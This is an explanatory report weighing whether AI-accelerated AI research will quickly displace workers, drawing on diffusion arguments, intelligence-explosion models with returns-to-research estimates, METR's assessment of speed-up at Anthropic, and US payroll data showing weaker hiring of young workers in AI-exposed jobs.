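# Would AI that speeds up research quickly displace workers, and what could delay it?

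## What is the dispute about?

AI systems now do a large share of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which researchers call AI R&D automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Most people's work looks easier than that, so if AI can do the work of top researchers, why would it not soon do ordinary jobs too?

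In *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*, the commentator Wolfgang Munchau (2026) worries less about mathematicians than about everyone else. But he also notes that AI has not replaced radiologists, and predicts that mathematicians will still have work too, interpreting AI's proofs and asking new questions.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and one of Chan's co-authors, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) revisits the forecast. US regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Hinton was roughly right about the technology but wrong about the jobs. The article finds that newer warnings rely on a similar inference from what AI can do to what will happen to workers.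 One example is the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. The economist Noah Smith reports in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026) that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's technology world expects AI mainly to push people out of work, but that most of them have no concrete argument for it.

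### From a research result to a lost job

A concrete argument for or against rapid displacement has to address several steps. Faster research yields more capable models. A developer releases a model, someone builds a usable product on it, and firms adopt the product. Employers need fewer people or advertise fewer openings only after the product takes over some tasks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists behind the essay and newsletter AI as Normal Technology, group these steps into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a company creates a new language model (invention), someone uses it to power a better legal research tool (innovation), and law firms adopt the tool widely (diffusion). Diffusion here means the spread of a working technology through firms and institutions, including the reorganisation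 needed to use it.

Each step has its own delay. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The developer may then hold the model back. Alpöge, for example, worked with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. A released model still needs more work before it becomes a product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A legal tool also has to be reliable. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, that a court may throw out a brief over one invented citation.

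Adoption takes longer than counts of users suggest. By August 2024 about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan notes that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The figures are two years old, but they illustrate why Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but they may use it rarely or for trivial things.

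The last steps go from automating tasks to losing jobs. A radiologist reads scans, but also checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, talks to colleagues and signs the report. Software that reads scans takes over only one of these tasks. Whether the hospital then employs fewer radiologists depends on how easily it can separate that task from the rest, and on how many more scans doctors order once reading them becomes cheap.

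Narayanan also matches each stage with the kind of evidence that bears on it. Benchmarks measure methods. Uplift studies test products by giving an AI tool to some people and withholding it from others. Surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics track the deeper reorganisation. A famous proof is therefore strong evidence about methods but weak evidence about that reorganisation.

### What counts as displacement

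Displacement means people losing work, hours or job openings because AI does their tasks. Gross displacement is the total of these losses, and net displacement is that total minus the new jobs that appear.

An imaginary insurer employs 100 claims handlers. After buying an AI system, it lays off 10 of them, leaves 15 vacancies empty that it would otherwise have filled, and hires 8 people to supervise the system. Gross displacement is 25 and net displacement is 17, but a newspaper that counted only layoffs would report 10. The empty vacancies matter because much of the adjustment may happen there. Tawil suggests that law firms, consultancies and banks might keep their senior staff and take on fewer juniors each year, in which case the people who lose out would be those who were never hired. People can also lose out when net displacement is small, because the 8 supervisors may not come from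 among the 25 people who lost or missed out on a job.

Displacement is also separate from economic growth. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. If the kiosks serve as many customers as the cashiers did, output per worker quadruples, total output stays the same, and three jobs disappear. By contrast, Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23 percent, because they used the machines to make new products. GDP growth alone therefore would not show whether AI had displaced workers.

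This is why agreeing on speed would not settle the whole argument about jobs. Tawil sorts the participants into three groups: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, while the patient expect the same process to take several decades, so these two groups disagree mostly about timing. The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes, and they could accept the fastest timetable and still predict low net displacement.

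### AGI and the diffusion gap

People arguing about timing often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. That cost depends on compute, the hardware and running time developers need to train AI, test ideas and run AI workers.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, uses a slightly different threshold. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. That definition leaves out cost. A model that could do an accountant's job only by using compute that cost more than the accountant's salary might meet Alexander's definition but would not meet the one above.

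Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. This includes the time it takes to release the model, spread it through society, clear regulatory hurdles, and adapt it to particular uses. Alexander gives even odds that the gap lasts less than ten years.

Under this definition, the gap starts only once AGI exists, so a long gap is compatible with very fast research. It ends when AI does half of the jobs that make up knowledge work, regardless of how many people have found other work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will necessarily know when a developer has built AGI, even after the fact. If they are right, nobody could say when the gap began.

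### The two arguments

The case for delay runs as follows.

1. Capability is not deployment. AI displaces workers only when employers use it.
2. Wide deployment needs physical capital (chips, power, robots), reorganised workplaces, and permission from regulators and others with a veto.
3. These things take years to obtain.
4. So displacement lags behind capability by years.

History supports premise 3. Factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electric power. But history alone would show only that deployment has been slow so far, without superhuman AI. To extend the argument to the future, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems themselves, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their original essay says the argument applies "even if progress in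 AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", a line that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are a little less certain in the newsletter, where they allow in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI keeps building better AI.

The case for speed starts from that loop.

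1. Each of the delays is a problem that research can shorten.
2. Superhuman AI researchers would be very numerous and very fast.
3. So once they exist, the lag between capability and displacement shrinks.

On premise 2, Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that the compute one leading developer has today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. If those AI researchers improved their successors, they might cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that this might lead to a "vast population of superhuman AI agents" that could develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within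 a year or two. Practical obstacles to using AI, such as getting an insurer to change its software, seem small by comparison.

Premise 1 is harder to quantify, and its defenders mostly argue by example. Companies adopted computers slowly in part because they first had to hire IT staff and security experts. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical firm that signs a contract with an AI company today. The AI starts connecting itself to the firm's systems tomorrow, with a plan for training the human employees. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI companies with superintelligence to use it on other bottlenecks too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, granting that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

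The AI Futures Project's second reply to the case for delay does not depend on superhuman researchers. The Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. For example, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. On this view, people can already use current AI without some of the reorganisation that is necessary according to premise 2 of the case for delay.

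Some of the disagreement comes from people picturing different points in time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan predicts a gradual effect on the rest of the world whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra expects that outsiders may feel the change suddenly, but she grants that replacing every job would take a long time because the most cautious adopters, in fields like medicine and law, would be the last to automate. She focuses on where the first explosive consequences would appear. Mass displacement would come sometime after the first job is replaced and before the last, and neither of them says exactly when.

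People also tend to confuse this dispute with one about when superhuman AI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises two guests' disagreement about a similar forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's forecast and still expect most office workers to keep their jobs for another decade.

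### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four steps must happen one after another before workers in some occupation lose their jobs, and the steps take 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. Now suppose automated research makes some of these steps ten times faster.

| Link | No speed-up (years) | Only model development speeds up (years) | Everything but the last link speeds up (years) |
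|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a capable model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Building products on it | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Adoption by firms | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Reorganisation and permission | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total wait | 10 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

If a tenfold speed-up in research shortens only the research link, job losses come less than a year sooner. If it also shortens every other link except reorganisation and permission, the wait falls by more than half, to 4.6 years, and reorganisation and permission make up 87 percent of that. A hundredfold speed-up would add little, leaving waits of 9.01 and 4.06 years respectively. Halving the time for reorganisation and permission would do far more, cutting the 4.6 years to 2.6. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how fast AI research will go and still differ by several years about when jobs will be lost, because they disagree about which links it shortens.

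The example's least realistic assumption is that the steps happen strictly one after another. Firms adopt today's models while developers train the next ones, so the waits overlap. A firm that has already reorganised around a weak model might also switch to a much stronger one in far less than four years.

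## How far has AI sped up research, and does that skill carry over to other jobs?

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and engineering work that AI completed by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1 to 26 percent. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work.

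These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster research goes. A team whose AI writes four-fifths of its code might move five times as fast, or it might spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into engineering and research, and writing code is only part of the engineering.

### Longer tasks and famous proofs

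The evaluation group METR's best-known measure of AI models is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach three working months, or roughly 500 hours, by early 2028.

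The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A 27-hour horizon also means that the model fails at half the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a contractor.

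AI has produced more striking results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The agents showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof. Such checking gives an AI fast, reliable feedback that most jobs don't provide.

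### Is research really going faster?

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

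METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of about 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

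Anthropic's speedup may have come from a training technique rather than from AI doing research. In a comment on METR's findings, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which are trained by reinforcement learning, a process that rewards a model for successful attempts. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that jump. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same technique. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit this reading, because OpenAI's earlier jump raises the baseline.

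Data on pretraining loss suggest a speed-up at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. A logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

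Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes in a later stage. The late arrival of reasoning models therefore cannot account for OpenAI's curve. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem in early 2026, could apply two years of human research all at once. People who doubt the speed-up therefore need a separate explanation for each company, but both explanations are plausible, and neither METR's index nor OpenAI's loss curve can rule them out.

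To double the pace of AI progress, AI would have to more than double the speed of researchers' own work, because research also needs compute and AI does not double the number of chips. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had suggested that the necessary boost was about ten times larger than the one it was seeing, which would mean roughly fortyfold. This large disagreement about how much researchers' speed matters affects any forecast of what happens when AI makes them faster still.

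*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes METR's estimate as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts) within a year, though a one-off doubling would matter much less.

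### The feedback loop

If AI keeps building better AI, the acceleration can compound. But each further improvement takes more effort as researchers use up the easy ideas. Economists measure the balance between these effects with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

If AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. When r equals 1, the larger workforce just offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows, while if r is above 1, each comes sooner.

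The table shows how quickly the three cases diverge. In each case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use. The bottom row uses their average estimates, and the other rows assume ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 36 |
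| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 |

The model behind these numbers is dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

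Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues rely on, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r, which is λ/β, is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. Software quality has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time they take, starting with 4.5 months for the first. The total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

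The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which the loop would fade. The average λ of 1.40 also looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, but people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. For that reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes λ as at most 1. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the 17 months become about 23, which is still fast. A bigger caveat is that the 17 months begin only when AI does all AI research, and at Anthropic the share it completed with only high-level supervision was 26 percent in August.

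### Four things that could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs.

Estimates of r are already meant to account for diminishing returns, but they may be too high. They come from years when developers' compute was also growing rapidly. Some software improvements work well only at large scale, so part of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

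Compute also matters because researchers need it to test ideas. If every test has to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. It might if tests that use little compute can predict what works at scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that the compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress needs experiments as well as ideas. They also cite an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' effort and experiments were equally hard to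 substitute for each other, an acceleration from software alone would run out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Factories may be a poor guide to AI companies, however, and Erdil and Barnett concede that they know of no good estimate for AI research. Kaplan, drawing on evidence from inside one company, reports that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

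The effect of hard-to-automate tasks depends on how AI improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes between efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and capability, which adds to the kinds of work it can do. Standard models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In a model that separates them, if only efficiency improves, AI is held up by the remaining tasks that people must still do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

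Each kind of progress has its own version of r:

- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / (β(1 − σ))

Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion depends on how much a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises research output per unit of compute, how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and how easily tasks can substitute for one another. An explosion requires capability returns and efficiency returns to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns at only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so an explosion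 would be less likely if that compute runs short.

The last friction is the length of training runs. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time". If a three-month training run sets that time, AI can help build its successor only four times a year, however large each improvement is. Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten it. They might shorten it for a while by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far that can go.

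Lorica reports that METR's evaluators found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings are useful evidence about the next year, but much weaker evidence about a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up, where shortages that barely matter today could become decisive.

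### Could an AI researcher do other jobs?

Even if AI research becomes a self-accelerating loop, it is not obvious that better AI researchers would give an insurer an AI that can handle claims. Ord notes that many models of an intelligence explosion actually describe an efficiency explosion, in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers that do not necessarily become more intelligent. A million copies of an AI that cannot deal with an angry customer would not give the insurer one that can, unless some of them worked out how to build it.

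Erdil and Barnett think AI will take over much ordinary work before it can take over research.

1. A researcher's job involves far more than abstract reasoning.
2. The rest of the job requires agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, as well as keeping track of long projects, using images and software, coordinating with colleagues and often handling equipment.
3. An AI that can do all of that can also do most other jobs.
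4. Those other jobs are worth much more in total than research jobs.
5. So companies will automate a large share of ordinary work before AI fully takes over research.

Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, including writing articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The top-ranked task, following safety rules with toxic materials, requires vision and physical handling. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks in 12 common research occupations and found a similar pattern.

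For the fourth step, they note that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research and development labour. They estimate that public and private research spending accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Firms also capture only part of the value of their discoveries, because others can copy them. A company with an AI that could do both research and other work would therefore usually earn more by selling it to offices and shops than by using it to run laboratories.

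If they are right, workers would see several disruptive waves of automation before any intelligence explosion, with AI taking over jobs step by step over several years or even decades. This is slower than the most dramatic forecasts, but it means workers could not count on a burst of scientific breakthroughs as an early warning.

The argument is stronger for medicine than for AI, because medical scientists do physical work such as preparing tissue samples, while AI researchers can do nearly all their work on a computer. It is also about *fully* automating research, and research can speed up long before that. Erdil and Barnett wrote that automating parts of research, including much of the coding, had brought only marginal gains. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is evidence that the gains are no longer marginal.

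### Why AI research might come first

Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. The work is mostly digital, and its results are often easy to measure. For example, a test can show whether a change to the training code improved the model. The companies also have unmatched data on their own workflows, and the first to automate the work gains a large advantage over competitors.

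AI researchers' high salaries are another reason to automate their work early. The first AI that can do a remote worker's whole job may be expensive to run, so it makes sense to use it where people cost the most. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in most jobs. If an AI proposes a hundred experiments and one leads to a better model, the other 99 may not matter much, whereas a payroll system that gets one payslip in a hundred wrong is a serious problem. No regulator requires a licensed human to choose the next experiment, either.

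Critics of Erdil and Barnett also reply that governments may not prioritize the uses of AI that add the most to the economy. Automating retail work might raise GDP more than automating research into chips, cyberattacks or weapons, but a country that automated this research first would gain power over its rivals. Competition could therefore push governments to put such research ahead of consumer services. In that case, scarce compute might go to research while most office workers still had their jobs.

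Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes how an intelligence explosion and broad economic change could come in either order. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. In a "turbocharged economy", increasingly capable AI spreads through many industries and displaces many workers before the intelligence explosion. Forethought doubts that the silent version deserves as much attention as it gets, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing AI already seems close to being able to transform parts of the economy. The two could also mix, with AI companies automating most of their research while their customers automate some of the same digital tasks, such as programming, but not the rest of their work.

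### The Goodhart Singularity

Automating AI research might also fail to produce generally able AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI cannot learn most jobs without practising them, and that it can get most of that practice only by working in the real economy. In Reed's view, AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep scoring higher on the tests available there, but the gains would not carry over to work outside.

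Reed notes that AI is best at tasks for which the internet contains the work itself. Programmers have posted enormous amounts of code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to write it. For most other jobs, people have posted only descriptions and advice, such as books about negotiation. Reed compares training AI on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI would need tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach its current coding ability, and claims that AI is in roughly that position for most jobs today.

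Reed argues that even if superhuman AI researchers invented methods that learn from much less data, those methods would not help where the relevant data do not exist. Reed does not expect simulations to fill the gap either. AI researchers would struggle to tell whether a simulated restaurant was realistic without running a real one, and a restaurant owner also has to learn what customers want, which customers reveal only by choosing. The most promising way around the lack of data is continual learning, in which an AI learns a job while doing it, as people do, but Reed thinks developers would still need a varied supply of real problems to find out which learning method works.

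Chan and colleagues partly agree about data. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have avoided this limit by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. It is unclear how widely that approach works, and in fields such as biology AI may have to rely on feedback that is slower and costs more.

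Reed's argument is strongest against the idea of an AI that emerges from a sealed data centre already able to do everything. It applies less well to actual AI companies, which already have hundreds of millions of users and sell to firms in many industries. A reader commenting on Reed's essay suggests that online software businesses, which are easy to enter, could supply plenty of practice at low cost. The same reader notes that models sometimes start to generalise abruptly after long training, so developers could not count on a gradual approach.

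If AI has to learn each occupation on the job, a breakthrough in AI research would not immediately make it a competent accountant, and displacement would spread from one occupation to the next. But AI companies would then have a strong reason to get their systems into workplaces quickly. Reed suggests they might take over whole industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves instead of waiting for existing firms to adopt AI. That could make displacement slower across the economy but very fast in the industries they pick.

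### Tests of judgement

One way to test whether the skill carries over is to give AI work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged that none of the tests would be useful to them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

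Designing evaluations is professional work with a real customer, and METR's verdict of zero contrasts sharply with a 27-hour horizon on checkable work. But the verdict comes from one narrow kind of job, and the people who judged the results are unusually demanding users. The tasks are also part of AI research, so they show that AI has gaps even there but provide little direct evidence about sales, nursing or management.

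Software offers a closer comparison, because both automatic tests and people can judge the same piece of work. SWE-bench tests AI on fixing problems in real software projects and marks the fixes automatically. Reed cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass. The tests check whether the program works, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. If the gap between passing a test and satisfying a person is this wide in programming, where AI has had the most practice, it is unlikely to be smaller in jobs with no automatic tests.

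Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. They also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So AI's judgement can be better than an expert's on one part of a job and unreliable on the next, which makes it hard to hand the whole job to AI. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so an employer who tried AI a year ago and gave up could get better results today.

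## What has happened to jobs while research sped up?

If faster AI research quickly puts people out of work, some of the losses should already be visible. METR's index suggests that Anthropic has improved its models nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and by then AI had been taking over programming tasks for months. The years 2025 and 2026 are therefore a partial test of the link between faster research and job losses.

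The test is only partial because today's AI is not the superhuman researcher that the argument for rapid displacement assumes. Until such AI exists, supporters of that argument can accept a lag as long as the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so small job losses would be consistent with both views. Large losses would have been more informative, because they would mean that employers can replace people within a year or two without superhuman AI.

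### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The study was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Occupations are sorted into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models, as rated by GPT-4.

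Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110 percent). It still grew in about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

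Almost all of the shortfall comes from weaker hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as young workers in other occupations. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the shortfall. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

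Some details point to AI as the cause. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in each occupation, and separates requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where requests to do a task were one standard deviation more common. Requests for help were not linked to slower growth for these workers, and were linked to slightly faster growth for workers in their forties. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell most in the states where people use Claude most.

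Two other checks weaken the result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, it shrinks from 19 to 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If AI mainly replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. But the smaller numbers are closer to the truth if something else hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

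The second check compares the payrolls with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey, with an interval from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster than the rest in the survey data. A change in how the government weights the survey may explain some of this, but the ADP sample leans towards large firms, and some young people may have found work at firms outside it. The 19 percent figure is therefore decent evidence about office work at larger companies but weak evidence about the whole economy.

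### Why the whole economy looks stable

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks the whole US labour market for effects of AI. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted an earlier edition that described "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

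If AI were destroying some jobs and creating others, the occupational mix, or the share of workers in each occupation, would change quickly, even with low unemployment. In a review of the research, Brookings reports that the mix has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after the commercial computer era began in 1984 and the commercial internet era in 1996, and that the pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release.

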